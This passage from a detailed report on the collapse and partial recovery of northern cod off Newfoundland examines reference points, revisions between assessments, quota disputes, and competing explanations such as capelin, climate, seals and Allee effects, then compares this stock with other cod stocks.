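People inside the department disagreed about which rule to use. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, recommended an LRP equal to the SSB that gives half of the maximum recruitment, which he regarded as a more formal version of the old benchmark. Changing the assumptions about natural mortality changed that LRP by 48,000 tonnes, but changed an LRP set at 40% of the SSB at MSY by about 260,000 tonnes, more than the entire 2026 LRP. The choice of years to average over mattered even more. In one version of the model, it changed the SSB at MSY by about a million tonnes, and so the LRP based on it by about 400,000 tonnes.

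The October 2023 meeting nevertheless preferred the MSY rule, because it accounts for both how many young each spawner produces and how much those young later spawn. The rule also matched national policy, and the 1980s average had been a rough benchmark chosen from a short series. Some biological evidence also supports a lower LRP. The 2026 assessment estimated that recruitment since 2015, measured in the first year of life, was about 80% of the average before the collapse. But in the 2021 assessment, recruitment measured at age two was only 25% of its 1980s level. The models and comparison periods differ, but if both figures are roughly right, many more young cod now die before age two, and measuring recruitment in the first year makes it look healthier than it is.

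### Estimates that changed after the fact

The benchmark is not the only number that has moved. The three most recent assessments give very different figures for the same years, shown here as SSB in thousand tonnes:

| Assessment | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 462 | 425 | 342 | | |
| March 2025 | 541 | 496 | 444 | 524 | |
| March 2026 | 284 | 291 | 338 | 449 | 542 |

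The 2024 assessment suggested that the stock was shrinking. The 2025 assessment showed a dip and then a rebound to about the 2022 level. In the 2026 assessment, spawning stock biomass nearly doubled in four years. The 2026 estimate of 542,000 tonnes is almost identical to the 2025 assessment's estimate for 2022, so whether the stock has grown since 2022 depends on which assessment's estimate for that year is right.

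Scientists call such errors retrospective and test for them by removing the latest years of data and checking how much the model's estimates for earlier years change. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reported in *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) that the model tended to underestimate SSB and overestimate the LRP. A year later, the department changed the data in the model and lowered its SSB estimates sharply for 2022 and 2023, and less sharply for 2024 and 2025.

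For the 2026 assessment, the scientists left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards, which stopped the estimates from shifting as they added new years. Tagging data help scientists estimate the size of the stock. If fishers catch 20,000 tonnes and tag returns suggest they caught 4% of the tagged fish, the fishable stock is about 500,000 tonnes. If the returns suggest 2%, it is a million. Catches rose after the fishery reopened, but tag returns did not, so the tagging data implied lower fishing mortality and a larger stock than the reported catches and trawl surveys did.

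This made the model more stable, but stability doesn't prove that the discarded data were wrong. Fishers may have returned fewer tags. The estimated share that commercial fishers return had already fallen from 85% in 2001 to an average of 46% for 2019–2023, and the model would underestimate F if the share fell further than scientists realised. The tagging programme also had limited coverage in the north, where cod appear to be increasing. Alternatively, the surveys may be missing fish that spend the winter close to shore. Fisheries and Oceans Canada called the exclusion an interim measure and said the cause needed further investigation. The 2025 trawl survey, one of the main sources of the latest estimate, was also incomplete.

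These problems weaken the evidence for recent growth more than the evidence for the longer recovery. All three assessments put SSB in the hundreds of thousands of tonnes, compared with 26,000 in 2005. In the 2026 assessment, the 95% interval for the ratio of SSB to the LRP is 1.4 to 3.7, so the stock is very probably above the current LRP. The Healthy Zone begins at a ratio of 2, which is within that interval, so the stock may or may not have reached it.

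### The reopening and the dispute over quotas

People were arguing over catches well before the moratorium ended. In 2022 the department set the stewardship fishery's limit at 12,999 tonnes. The harvesters' union, FFAW-Unifor, had asked for 15,000. Its *Total Allowable Catches for the 2022 2J3KL Stewardship Fishery* (2022) claimed that the small fishery was not affecting the stock's growth. Oceana Canada (2022), a conservation charity, wanted the quota reduced because national policy required removals to be as low as possible while a stock was in the Critical Zone.

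The new LRP removed that obstacle. Oceans North, another conservation group, supported the revision when the department announced it (*New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management*, 2023). In 2024 the government lifted the moratorium and set a commercial quota of 18,947 tonnes. Reported catches rose from 13,083 tonnes in 2023 to 15,705 in 2024. Before the moratorium was lifted, Oceana Canada (2024) had argued that the stock was not growing, even though it had been above the revised LRP since 2016, and that larger removals would increase the risk of decline.

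The department's projections at the time gave some support to both sides. Its scientists estimated a 67% chance that the stock would be smaller in 2027 if removals stayed the same, and a 62% chance if there were none. The fishery therefore added little to the estimated risk, but the stock was more likely than not to shrink even without it.

In 2025 the government doubled the quota to 38,000 tonnes, which brought authorised removals from all sources to 42,867 tonnes. This was close to the highest scenario in the 2025 assessment, under which the stock had a 71% chance of declining by 2028. Reported catches for the calendar year were 28,245 tonnes. According to the 2026 assessment, spawning stock biomass nevertheless grew by about a fifth during 2025. This growth shows how uncertain the projections are, although a single year is not enough to refute a three-year projection.

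On 12 June 2026 the minister raised the quota again, to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) argued that the stock was healthy, that the total harvest rate would be 12%, and that a larger quota would support a year-round fishery. The ministry left the capelin quota unchanged to protect the cod's food supply. Inshore boats received 70% of the cod quota, and the share for larger boats rose from 3,800 to 11,806 tonnes.

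The harvest rate of 12% is consistent with total removals of about 66,000 tonnes, 55% more than in 2025. The closest scenario in the 2026 assessment is 64,301 tonnes:

| Yearly removals (tonnes) | Chance of decline by 2029 | Chance of Healthy Zone in 2029 | Chance of Critical Zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% | 1% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 68% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 60% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 53% | 8% |

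At these catch levels, fishing clearly affects the chance of decline. The projections also assume that capelin stay at their average level for 2024 to 2026, a period that includes two years near their highest level since the collapse.

The union, FFAW-Unifor, had welcomed the assessment in April in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026), saying that harvesters had seen strong signs of rebuilding for years. One of its fleet representatives reported high catch rates around Bonavista until early December, including a trip that landed over 60,000 pounds in three days, and took this as evidence that cod were not concentrated only in the north. His observations are useful evidence of where the fish are but weaker evidence of how many there are, since high commercial catch rates misled scientists in the 1980s.

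Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) attributed the "healthy" label largely to the lower LRP and upward revisions of SSB, and denied that the amount of cod had increased meaningfully. The comparison with the 2021 assessment supports its point about the LRP. Its claim about the amount of cod is harder to defend because the 2026 estimates show SSB rising from 338,000 to 542,000 tonnes in two years, although the size of that increase is uncertain because the tagging data were dropped. Oceana Canada also objected that capelin were at only about 20% of their pre-collapse level and that the department did not fully account for catches.

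Oceans North (2026) accepted that the stock was rebuilding but wanted total removals held at 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. It was also concerned about the recreational fishery, which the government had expanded a month earlier to seven days a week without comprehensive monitoring. According to the department's projections, the lower catch would have reduced the chance of decline by 2029 from about 44% to 36%. It would also have reduced the first-year quota by 21,000 tonnes. Whether that reduction is justified depends on how far one trusts the model, whose estimate for 2022 fell by almost half in a single revision.

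### What one stock can show

The northern cod stock stayed very small for a decade after the main fishery closed, but it later grew from about 26,000 tonnes of spawners to several hundred thousand. If there was a threshold below which the stock would have kept declining, 26,000 tonnes was above it in the conditions of 2005 to 2017. The same biomass may have been below the threshold in worse conditions, since the threshold rises when growth slows or predation increases.

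We cannot tell from a single stock which cause kept it low, because heavy fishing, the coldest water on record and the collapse of capelin came at nearly the same time in the early 1990s, and no second northern cod stock experienced only one of them. The recovery of the 1980s is a partial comparison, because it happened while boats were catching about 240,000 tonnes a year. But the stock was much larger at the start of that recovery, and capelin had not yet collapsed, so it does not isolate the effect of stock size.

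The record also cannot show how quickly northern cod would have returned if the moratorium had ended nearly all catches from 1992. The department allowed a commercial fishery when few fish remained and many of those were close to shore. An earlier and stricter closure might have started the growth of 2005 to 2017 several years sooner, or it might have made little difference if food was already too scarce.

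## Why northern cod stayed low: the rival explanations tested

Since the collapse, most northern cod deaths have come from causes other than recorded fishing. In its 2026 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated that fishing mortality (F) on cod aged five and over exceeded natural mortality (M) in most years from the 1950s to the 1980s. By its estimates, M has exceeded F ever since. M rose from below 0.4 to a peak of about 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. Since 1995 it has varied between 0.22 and 0.88, averaging 0.47. In 2025 it was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.49).

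With no fishing, about 8% of fish survive a year when M is 2.5, 63% when it is 0.47 and 77% when it is 0.26. The difference between the last two rates can determine whether the stock grows. Extra mortality that falls equally on all ages lowers a population's growth rate by the same amount, so raising M from 0.26 to 0.47 would more than cancel the growth rate of 0.17 that Myers and his co-authors estimated for this stock. The effect would be smaller if only adults died at the higher rate, but could still be large. An M of 0.47 is about 80% above 0.26, and in Kuparinen and Hutchings' simulation, a 75% increase in the main component of adult mortality severely delayed rebuilding.

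High natural mortality alone could therefore have kept the stock low. Most of the rival explanations are about what killed these fish, and one is that many of the deaths were not natural.

### How the model separates natural deaths from catches

Nobody counts natural deaths in the sea, so the model infers natural mortality (M) by subtracting fishing mortality (F) from total mortality. Suppose a survey index shows 1,000 five-year-old cod one year and 600 six-year-olds the next. Total mortality is $\ln(1000/600)$, or about 0.51. If tag returns, corrected for the tags that fishers don't send in, suggest that fishing killed 4% of the fish, F is about 0.05. The remaining 0.46 is M. The real model applies the same logic to all ages and years at once and also fits the catch records.

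M therefore includes anything that removes fish from the surveys without adding them to the reported catch. Fish that swim out of the survey area count as dead, although the department assumes that the stock mixes little with its neighbours. Unreported catches also count as natural deaths, and tags may not correct the error, because a crew that hides its catch is unlikely to return the tags. If fishers in the example had hidden as many fish as they reported, the true F would be 0.10 and the true M 0.41, but the survey results would be the same.

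Unreported catches are an unlikely explanation for the years since 2004. To bring natural mortality (M) down from its average of 0.47 to 0.26, they would have to add 0.21 to fishing mortality (F). True fishing mortality would then be more than five times the estimate, which is far beyond the 57% of extra catch that the model allows.

The early 1990s are harder to judge. If M had stayed at 0.4 in a year when the model's estimate is 2.5, people would have had to catch about 77% of the fish without reporting them. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador gives the 1992 spawning biomass as 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, so the unreported catch would have been roughly 55,000 to 85,000 tonnes. Unreported catches that large are conceivable before the moratorium, when crews were discarding undersized fish and European fleets were far exceeding their quotas outside the 200-mile limit. They are much less plausible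 in 1993 and 1994, after the main fishery had closed.

But the model may have the timing wrong, because it links natural mortality (M) in neighbouring years. In one version that Regular and four co-authors tested, the unexplained deviations in M had a correlation of about 0.77 from one year to the next. A burst of unreported catches just before the closure could therefore appear in the model partly as natural deaths after it. Unreported catches probably contributed to the collapse, but they don't explain well why numbers stayed low afterwards.

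Cod on the western Scotian Shelf and in the Bay of Fundy present the same problem. *Evaluating the potential impacts of grey seal predation and fishery bycatch/discards* (2023) could not attribute most of that stock's natural mortality to either seals or discarded fish, and did not rule out that it had underestimated deaths from fishing.

### Food

Capelin, the main prey of northern cod, feed on plankton. *Bottom-Up Regulation of Capelin, a Keystone Forage Species* describes the food web as wasp-waisted because one species, capelin, links the plankton to the large predators. Capelin collapsed in 1991, shortly before the cod reached their low point, and have not regained their earlier abundance. Fisheries and Oceans Canada set the limit reference point (LRP) for capelin at 640,000 tonnes on its acoustic survey index, the level it considered necessary for cod to recover to their 1983–1989 numbers.

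Regular and his co-authors added capelin to the cod model through the following equation, simplified here by leaving out the subscripts for age and year:

$$M = m\left(\frac{C}{B}\right)^{\beta} e^{\delta}$$

Here $m$ is a baseline rate, $C$ is the survey index of capelin, $B$ is the index of cod biomass from the previous autumn, and $\delta$ is the unexplained variation. If $\beta$ is negative, cod die faster when there are fewer capelin per cod. With a hypothetical $\beta$ of −0.3, halving the capelin per cod would multiply M by about 1.23, raising it from 0.30 to 0.37.

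The estimated effect of capelin on the cod's natural mortality (M) was negative, as expected, and statistically significant. When the researchers let the effect differ between age groups, it was clearest in older cod. But adding capelin reduced the model's measure of unexplained variation in M only from 0.281 to 0.258, so a lot of the variation had other causes or came from errors in the data.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada makes a stronger claim, that capelin account for most of the estimated M since 2010. This share is hard to interpret because the capelin term multiplies the baseline rate in the equation above, and both indices have arbitrary scales. Doubling the capelin index in every year would change the estimate of $m$ but not M, so the split between "baseline" and "capelin" depends partly on what level of capelin counts as normal. The link between changes in capelin and changes in M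 does not depend on that choice.

Cod that starve should be thin before they die, so measuring their condition gives a more direct test of starvation. In *Indexing starvation mortality to assess its role in the population regulation*, Regular, Buren and colleagues (2022) estimated the proportion of cod that were severely emaciated each year, correcting for the season of sampling. The proportion was higher in years when an assessment model estimated higher natural mortality (M). It was also associated with the availability of capelin and northern shrimp, both important prey. They concluded that food shortage had contributed to the collapse and then limited the recovery.

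Emaciation is good evidence that scarce capelin could kill cod, but it doesn't show how many starved. Samples miss the fish that have already died, and some of the thin fish recover. Weak cod may also be easier for predators to catch, so hunger and predation can both contribute to the same death.

Recent changes fit the food explanation fairly well. Cod body condition has improved since 2020, natural mortality (M) has declined, and capelin in 2024 and 2025 were near their highest level since the collapse. The cod stock then grew in 2025. However, the decline in M is weaker support than it appears because the assessment model now uses capelin to predict M, so a rise in capelin tends to lower the estimate of M even before surveys find more cod.

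One observation fits less well. Cod aged three and over have become shorter and lighter for their age since 2015, although their weight for a given length is now close to the average since 1977. Poor feeding when they were younger or a lasting change in how they grow could explain this.

Capelin, the main forage fish, collapsed at about the same time as the cod. This also counts against the simplest version of the cultivation effect, in which forage fish multiply once cod stop eating them. For the surviving cod to go hungry, capelin must have declined more steeply than cod, since otherwise each fish would have had at least as much to eat as before. Regular and his co-authors do describe the amount of capelin per cod as lower after the collapse, so food could have held back even a small stock. If it did, the underlying cause was whatever kept capelin scarce.

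### Cold and warm phases

Climate may be that underlying cause. In June 2025, Frédéric Cyr and seven co-authors from Fisheries and Oceans Canada published *Environmental Control on the Productivity of a Heavily Fished Ecosystem*, which covers climate and fisheries data since 1950. According to Memorial University's *Shifting environmental conditions contribute to northern cod collapse and recovery* (2025), they found alternating cold and warm phases of three to 20 years and linked the warm phases to more plankton and more productive groundfish, the fish that live near the seabed.

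They identified the phases with the Newfoundland and Labrador Climate Index, which combines ten measures of the physical environment, including sea ice (*Drivers of population dynamics and juvenile mortality in Northwest Atlantic harp seals*). A new phase begins when the index stays positive, or stays negative, for at least three years in a row.

The main episodes in the cod record roughly match the phases. Cyr's *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*, a summary of the research, describes the 1950s and 1960s as unusually warm and stable. The second-coldest year since the Second World War was 1972, during the first large decline in cod, and the coldest was 1991. Cod partly recovered during a mostly warm period that began in the late 1990s, and the recovery stalled around the short, intense cold spell of 2014 to 2017.

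Cold water may have reduced the food supply by disrupting the timing of the plankton. Retreating sea ice sets off the spring bloom of microscopic algae. The tiny crustaceans that capelin eat spend the winter dormant and feed on that bloom when they emerge. If the ice retreats at the wrong time, the crustaceans may miss the bloom, leaving less food for capelin and then for cod. *Drivers of population dynamics and juvenile mortality in Northwest Atlantic harp seals* presents this as a hypothesis and says that scientists only partly understand the links and delays between climate and prey.

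Several groundfish species that no commercial fishery targeted collapsed in the same years as cod, which overfishing of cod alone would not explain. But trawlers also catch other species by accident, so fishing could still have been a cause of those declines.

The index matches individual years less well. Cod stayed scarce until about 2005 even though the water had been mostly warm since the late 1990s, and spawning stock biomass (SSB) was still growing in 2014 and 2015, in the middle of the cold spell. Delays may explain some of this, because cod take several years to mature, so a good year for young fish affects the spawning stock only later. But if researchers can choose the delay after seeing the data, many patterns will appear to fit. The record since 1950 also contains few phases, so any apparent fit depends heavily on each one.

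The theory predicts that cod will become more productive if the warm phase that began around 2020 lasts. Surplus production, the amount by which growth and recruitment exceed natural losses, stayed near zero from 2017 to 2024 and then turned positive in 2025. That is encouraging, but it is only one year of data. Cyr also warns that the conditions behind the record catches of the 1960s have not returned in the past 50 years, so a warm phase may not restore the old stock.

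Forecasting the next phase is harder. The phases follow persistent patterns of air pressure over the northern hemisphere. Boyce, Cyr and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the impacts of climate change on fisheries resources* that the most important pattern in the region, the North Atlantic Oscillation, is difficult to predict and that climate models represent it poorly.

### Harp seals

Fishers have long blamed harp seals for the slow recovery. In the newest analysis, Tyler Eddy of Memorial University's Marine Institute and his colleagues examined the stomach contents of 7,710 seals and chemical traces of diet in their muscle, then used the results in a food web model. Eddy reported in The Conversation (2025) that from 2018 to 2020 seals ate 24 times as much Atlantic cod, Greenland halibut and American plaice as fisheries caught, and caused 17 times as many deaths. He concluded that cod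 assessments should include seal predation.

An official of the harvesters' union told CTV News that the research confirmed what harvesters had seen on the water. But the ratio of 24 between what seals eat and what fisheries catch covers three species together, and it is high partly because fisheries now catch so little. In the mid-1980s the ratio was about 1.5, according to the broadcaster VOCM, so it has risen about sixteenfold. Over the same period, reported catches of northern cod fell from roughly 240,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, a factor of about 24. If catches of the other two species fell similarly, the ratio would have risen this much even if seals were eating less fish. Eddy told VOCM that seals do eat less in total now than in the 1980s.

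For recovery, it is more useful to ask how many more cod there would be with fewer seals. Vajas and Eddy (2025), in *Exploring Ecosystem Impacts in Newfoundland and Labrador*, simulated the food web of seals, capelin and cod for three periods between 1983 and 2020. In the simulations, removing a quarter of the seals increased cod by only about 3% on the Newfoundland and Labrador Shelf and 8% on the Grand Banks, The Wildlife Society reports. A quarter of today's population of 4.4 million would be 1.1 million seals. The gain can be small even when seals eat many cod, because some of those cod would have died of other causes and the survivors compete for food.

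Seals may have mattered more when cod were at their scarcest. Regular and his co-authors tested this by adding the ratio of seal biomass to cod numbers to the assessment model. They compared versions of the model by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower score is better. The results for the versions with a constant baseline rate and the simplest capelin effect were:

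| Influences on M in the model | AIC above the best version |
|---|---|
| Capelin and seals | 0 |
| Seals only | 13.6 |
| Capelin only | 24.6 |
| Neither | 32.2 |

Seals improved the fit more than capelin did, even though the department's current assessment includes capelin and not seals. The two affected different fish. The seal effect was strongest on cod up to three years old, and researchers had found no cod older than seven in seal stomachs. A 2014 analysis by Buren and colleagues had found no important role for seals, but it used total biomass, of which fish aged two and younger make up less than a tenth. It could easily have missed heavy losses among young cod.

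The comparison still does not prove that seals killed those young cod. The ratio rises when cod numbers fall, even if seal numbers do not change, so any other cause that killed more young cod when they were scarce could produce the same improvement in fit. The model also allowed M for cod in their first year to change only through the seal ratio, so it had no other way to represent a bad year.

A second version of the model used the ages of more than 5,000 cod identified from ear bones in seal stomachs. It attributed a large part of M from the mid-1990s into the 2000s to seals. The researchers initially assumed that cod made up 3.2% of what seals ate, but let the model depart widely from that figure. Its estimates of how much cod the seals ate partly followed the climate index, so the researchers suspected that it might be attributing deaths from poor conditions to seals.

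Seals are a poor explanation for the initial peak in adult deaths. The estimates of M near 2.5 are for cod aged five and over, and seals mostly eat younger fish. M also fell sharply in 1995, before the seal population peaked at 7.5 million in 1998. The seal population has since declined by 41%. Heavy predation on young cod could have slowed the recovery between 1995 and 2005, and the later decline in seals could have helped the stock grow, but capelin and the climate were also changing during those years.

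### Fewer old fish and fewer spawning groups

Heavy fishing also left a younger stock, because older fish had been exposed to nets for longer. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, cod became shorter and lighter on average for their age during the collapse, their body condition worsened and they began to mature younger. Large females produce far more eggs than small ones, so a tonne of small, young spawners may produce fewer surviving young than a tonne of large ones.

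A cod that first spawns at five instead of seven is more likely to reproduce before it dies, which helps when natural mortality is high, but it puts energy into eggs that it could have used to grow. If fishing favoured fish with an inherited tendency to mature early, the change could take many generations to reverse. Hungry fish can also stay small without any genetic change, so measurements of size and maturity alone cannot show whether the stock has evolved.

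Losing a spawning group could also slow recovery, because the ground it used stays empty until other cod colonise it, even if the water and food are suitable. The near-absence of cod offshore in the mid-1990s suggests this may have happened. But the department treats the whole area as one stock and says its separate components are not well defined. Without a record of each group, nobody can tell how much of the lost offshore production was due to groups disappearing and how much to fish moving.

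Poor reproduction does not appear to be the main problem today. Recruitment is about 80% of the pre-collapse average, even though the spawning stock is much smaller than in the 1980s. If these estimates are right, each tonne of spawners is producing at least as many young as it did then.

### Whether anyone has shown an Allee effect

Peter Shelton and Brian Healey asked in 1999 whether scientists should dismiss depensation, or an Allee effect, as a reason the stock had not recovered. Only four years had passed since the low point of 1995, too few to distinguish a stock below a threshold from one going through several bad years.

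Later work has not settled the matter. Regular and colleagues note that Buren and colleagues found signs of depensation in 2014 even though they rejected seals as an important cause. The newer seal model assumes that a fixed number of seals kills a larger share of young cod when cod are scarce, which would be a possible mechanism for depensation. Regular and colleagues point out that seals may instead switch to more abundant prey, as in a predator pit, although many of the alternatives were also scarce in the 1990s. They add that higher losses among young fish need not reduce the growth of the whole stock.

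The assessment model itself is badly suited to finding an Allee effect in recruitment. The versions that Regular and his co-authors extended use a Beverton–Holt curve, in which the number of recruits $R$ depends on the spawning stock $S$ as

$$R = \frac{\alpha S}{1 + bS}$$

Recruits per spawner are then $\alpha/(1 + bS)$, which always rises as the stock shrinks. Under an Allee effect, recruits per spawner would fall as an already small stock shrank further. The model lets individual years deviate from the curve, but the curve still pulls the estimates towards a pattern with no Allee effect.

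The latest estimates imply about 2,900 recruits per tonne of spawners in 2022 and 2,300 in 2026, so recruitment per spawner fell as the stock grew. This is the reverse of an Allee effect, but the curve makes this result more likely, and the confidence interval for recruitment in 2022 runs from 0.39 to 1.78 billion fish. The stock was also far larger in both years than when it failed to grow in the 1990s.

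The acceleration in growth after 2010 is better evidence. It rules out a fixed threshold above about 26,000 tonnes of spawners, but not a weak Allee effect. A stock can also stay just above a threshold for years, as the one in the worked example did, and then grow faster as it moves away. Northern cod broadly followed that pattern, but better food and fewer fishing deaths would produce the same acceleration.

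The stall in growth from 2016 to 2024 is harder to attribute to an Allee effect, because the stock was by then more than ten times its 2005 size. If small numbers had been the main obstacle, the stock should have kept growing until it was much closer to its upper limit. Either that limit had fallen, perhaps because there was less food, or conditions had worsened. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy*, the contributor Rice said the stock was well above any point of depensation, but doubted that any management strategy could make it substantially larger under the conditions then. The 2026 assessment has since estimated that the stock grew by about a fifth in 2025, which supports his first claim more than his second.

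### Which of the five reasons fit

Different reasons fit different parts of the record, so asking for a single cause of the whole period is misleading.

| Reason | Where it fits best | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continued harvesting | Hidden catches around 1992; inshore fisheries until 2003 | Good as a contributor before 2003, weak since 2004 |
| Slow recovery | Growth from 2005 to 2017 | Good, because growth was close to the predicted rate |
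| Feedback | Predation on scarce young cod from 1995 to 2005 | Suggestive |
| Environmental change | Cold water and scarce capelin in the early 1990s and after 2014 | Good, but the size of the effect is uncertain |
| Destroyed capacity | Possible loss of spawning groups | Weak |

Slow population growth cannot explain why the stock stayed low for the first decade. A stock growing at 0.17 a year would have become more than five times larger between 1995 and 2005, but this one remained very small. Either more cod than usual were dying or fewer were surviving to adulthood. Fishing contributed until 2003, but natural mortality was also high. Food shortage is the best-supported explanation for the high adult mortality, given the evidence of thin fish. Seals plausibly explain some of the losses among young cod.

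Environmental change has the strongest support as the main reason the stock remained far below its old size after 2004. The evidence includes emaciated cod, the link between capelin and cod's natural mortality, and the collapse of other species. The case is only moderately strong because nobody has established why capelin failed to recover. If the removal of cod and other groundfish kept capelin scarce, the shortage would be part of a feedback. Capelin might also be responding directly to the climate, which would make the shortage an outside cause.

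More elaborate statistics have not removed this uncertainty. *Identifying and assessing nonlinear drivers of capelin and Atlantic cod population dynamics* (Steele, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used convergent cross-mapping to test 12 possible influences on the two species. If capelin affect cod, cod numbers should carry traces of past capelin numbers, so a model should be able to estimate the capelin series from the cod series. For cod, five influences passed the test: capelin, catch, Greenland halibut, sea surface temperature and the running total of the climate index.

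The researchers then changed each influence slightly and recorded how the predicted biomass of cod responded. More capelin raised the prediction, as expected. But larger catches also raised it, sometimes by unrealistic amounts. This reversed cause and effect, because catches had been high when cod were plentiful and low after the moratorium. Greenland halibut, which collapsed and recovered under many of the same conditions, was a better predictor of cod than capelin or temperature.

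Steele and colleagues rejected the effect of catch as spurious and accepted the effect of capelin as probably real. Both decisions are sensible, but they relied on what biologists already knew about fishing and feeding, because both effects had passed the test. The capelin model also predicted cod very poorly over the full series, with a correlation of −0.03 between predictions and observations. The correlation rose to 0.79 when the researchers left out 1987 to 1991, the years before the collapse.

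More years of data will help only if the possible causes stop changing together. If capelin declined while the water stayed warm, for example, scientists could see whether cod numbers tracked food or temperature. Similarly, they could test the effect of predation if seal numbers kept falling while capelin stayed steady.

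## Other fisheries: which stocks returned, which did not, and why

For northern cod, fishing, food, predators and climate changed together, but other stocks experienced different combinations of these changes. Boats kept fishing some stocks after they collapsed and nearly stopped fishing others. Some stocks live near the warm limit of their species' range and others near the cold limit. Comparing many stocks can show which conditions usually accompany recovery, and close studies of a few show what hindered it.

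### Comparisons across many stocks

*Collapse and Recovery of Marine Fishes* (Hutchings, 2000) challenged the belief that marine fish recover quickly. Many stocks of cod, haddock and flatfish had recovered little or not at all years after losing a large part of their spawning biomass. Herring and related species, which mature early, did better. Slow recovery is evidently common, but a stock may also stay small simply because people keep fishing it.

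In *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations* (2013), Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues asked whether overfished stocks were slow to recover because overfishing had damaged their ability to grow or because managers had not cut catches enough. They concluded that moderately overfished stocks could rebuild quickly once fishing fell. After long, intense overfishing, rebuilding took longer and its timing was much harder to predict.

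Hilborn and colleagues (2014) doubted that Allee effects explain many failed recoveries. *Continued decline of a collapsed population of Atlantic cod (Gadus morhua)* (Neuenhoff, Swain and colleagues, 2019) cites that work for the view that Allee effects due to poor reproduction may be rare, or hard to detect at the levels to which most stocks have fallen. Cutting the catch should usually be enough for recovery if the effects are rare, but not necessarily if they are only hard to detect.

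The comparison by Sguotti and colleagues covers only cod. They chose 19 stocks that had all collapsed, so their count of eleven still depleted cannot show how often other species fail to return. Their cusp model is useful because it states exactly what a sudden jump would mean. The stock is in balance when

$$Z^3 - \beta Z = \alpha$$

Here $Z$ is a rescaled measure of spawning stock biomass (SSB), $\alpha$ depends on fishing mortality (F) and $\beta$ depends on temperature. If $\beta$ is −1, each value of $\alpha$ gives one stock size, so the stock shrinks and grows smoothly as fishing changes. If $\beta$ is 3, there are two stable sizes whenever $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2. As heavier fishing lowers $\alpha$, a large stock stays fairly large until $\alpha$ passes −2 and then drops. It remains small until $\alpha$ rises back above 2. Temperature therefore determines whether the stock can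 recover at the same fishing levels at which it declined.

Warming raised $\beta$ and made jumps more likely in most of the stocks, but it lowered $\beta$ in Icelandic and northeast Arctic cod, which live in cold water and benefit from some warming. Studying North Sea cod alone could not have revealed this difference.

In the cusp model's estimates, heavier fishing went with a smaller stock, as expected, in all nine stocks from Iceland eastwards for which the model passed the researchers' checks. In six of the seven western stocks, heavier fishing went with a larger stock, and this effect was statistically significant in northern cod and Grand Bank cod. The reason is probably that managers cut fishing when the western stocks collapsed, the same reversal of cause and effect that Steele and colleagues encountered in northern cod. The model can therefore describe the persistence of the western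 collapses, but its fishing term does not explain them.

Sguotti and colleagues have stronger evidence about how the collapses began. All the stocks except northern cod and Norwegian coastal cod collapsed while fishing mortality was well above the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Fishing at or below that rate would have kept the stocks larger and, according to the model, less vulnerable to warming.

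### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Studies can disagree about the same stock because they use different benchmarks. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, NAFO Division 4T-4Vn (November-April), Atlantic Cod* (2024) reports that the stock had 102,000 tonnes of spawners when its fishery closed in 1993 and about 120,000 tonnes in 1997. Scientists later set its limit reference point (LRP), the level below which a stock is in the Critical Zone, at 80,000 tonnes, so the stock was above it in both years. They have since raised the LRP to 210,000 tonnes, which puts the stock deep in the Critical Zone in both years. A study that counts stocks below their LRP would therefore classify this stock differently depending on when the researchers downloaded the LRP.

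Studies also differ in how they measure fishing after a collapse. If a quota cut is counted as reduced fishing, a stock may appear not to have responded to the reduction when boats were still taking the same share of it. Fishing mortality is a better measure, though estimates of it can miss unreported catches.

Few stocks have been observed many times at very low numbers, and even in those, researchers can miss an Allee effect if they look at only one part of the life cycle. Most searches compare recruits with spawners. In southern Gulf cod, recruits per spawner did not fall as the stock shrank, but adult natural mortality rose steeply. A search based on recruitment would find no Allee effect in this stock, although it is one of the best candidates for one. Researchers find the effects more often when their data and methods are better suited to the question. Perälä and colleagues cite an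 analysis that found them in four of nine herring stocks.

A reported recovery can also disappear when biomass estimates are later revised. *Stock Assessment Models Overstate Sustainability of the World's Fisheries* (Edgar et al., 2024) compared original biomass estimates with later estimates for the same years. For overfished stocks, the original estimates tended to be too high, and many of the reported increases were inaccurate.

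Assessments that overestimate recent years can make a stable stock look as if it is recovering. Suppose a stock stays at 20,000 tonnes, and each assessment overestimates the latest year by 30% and the year before by 15%, but gets older years right. The last four estimates will be 20,000, 20,000, 23,000 and 26,000 tonnes, which looks like the start of a recovery. A year later, new data will lower the last two figures, but the same rise will appear one year further on, so the stock will always seem to have just begun to grow. A study that takes one estimate per stock from the most recent assessment would count it as recovering.

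### St Pierre Bank cod and its estimated threshold

St Pierre Bank cod live off the south coast of Newfoundland, in management area 3Ps. They are the stock for which Perälä and colleagues found that models with an Allee effect fitted much better than models without one. One of the two better models was

$$R = \frac{R_\infty}{1 + (S_{50}/S)^c}$$

where $R$ is the number of recruits, $S$ is spawning stock biomass (SSB), $R_\infty$ is the largest possible number of recruits and $S_{50}$ is the SSB that produces half of it. If $c$ is 1, this is the same Beverton–Holt curve as in the northern cod model. If $c$ is greater than 1, recruits per spawner fall once the stock is small enough. With $c = 2$, for example, cutting the stock from $S_{50}$ to a tenth of $S_{50}$ cuts the number of recruits by a factor of about 50. The other model, known as Saila–Lorda, differs mainly at high numbers, where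 recruitment declines again.

The researchers then estimated an "Allee-effect threshold", the point below which each added tonne of spawners brings more extra recruits than the tonne before it. They ran the models with two sets of limits on how large $R_\infty$ and the matching spawning stock could be:

| Model | Threshold with wide limits (95% interval) | Threshold with limits halved (95% interval) |
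|---|---|---|
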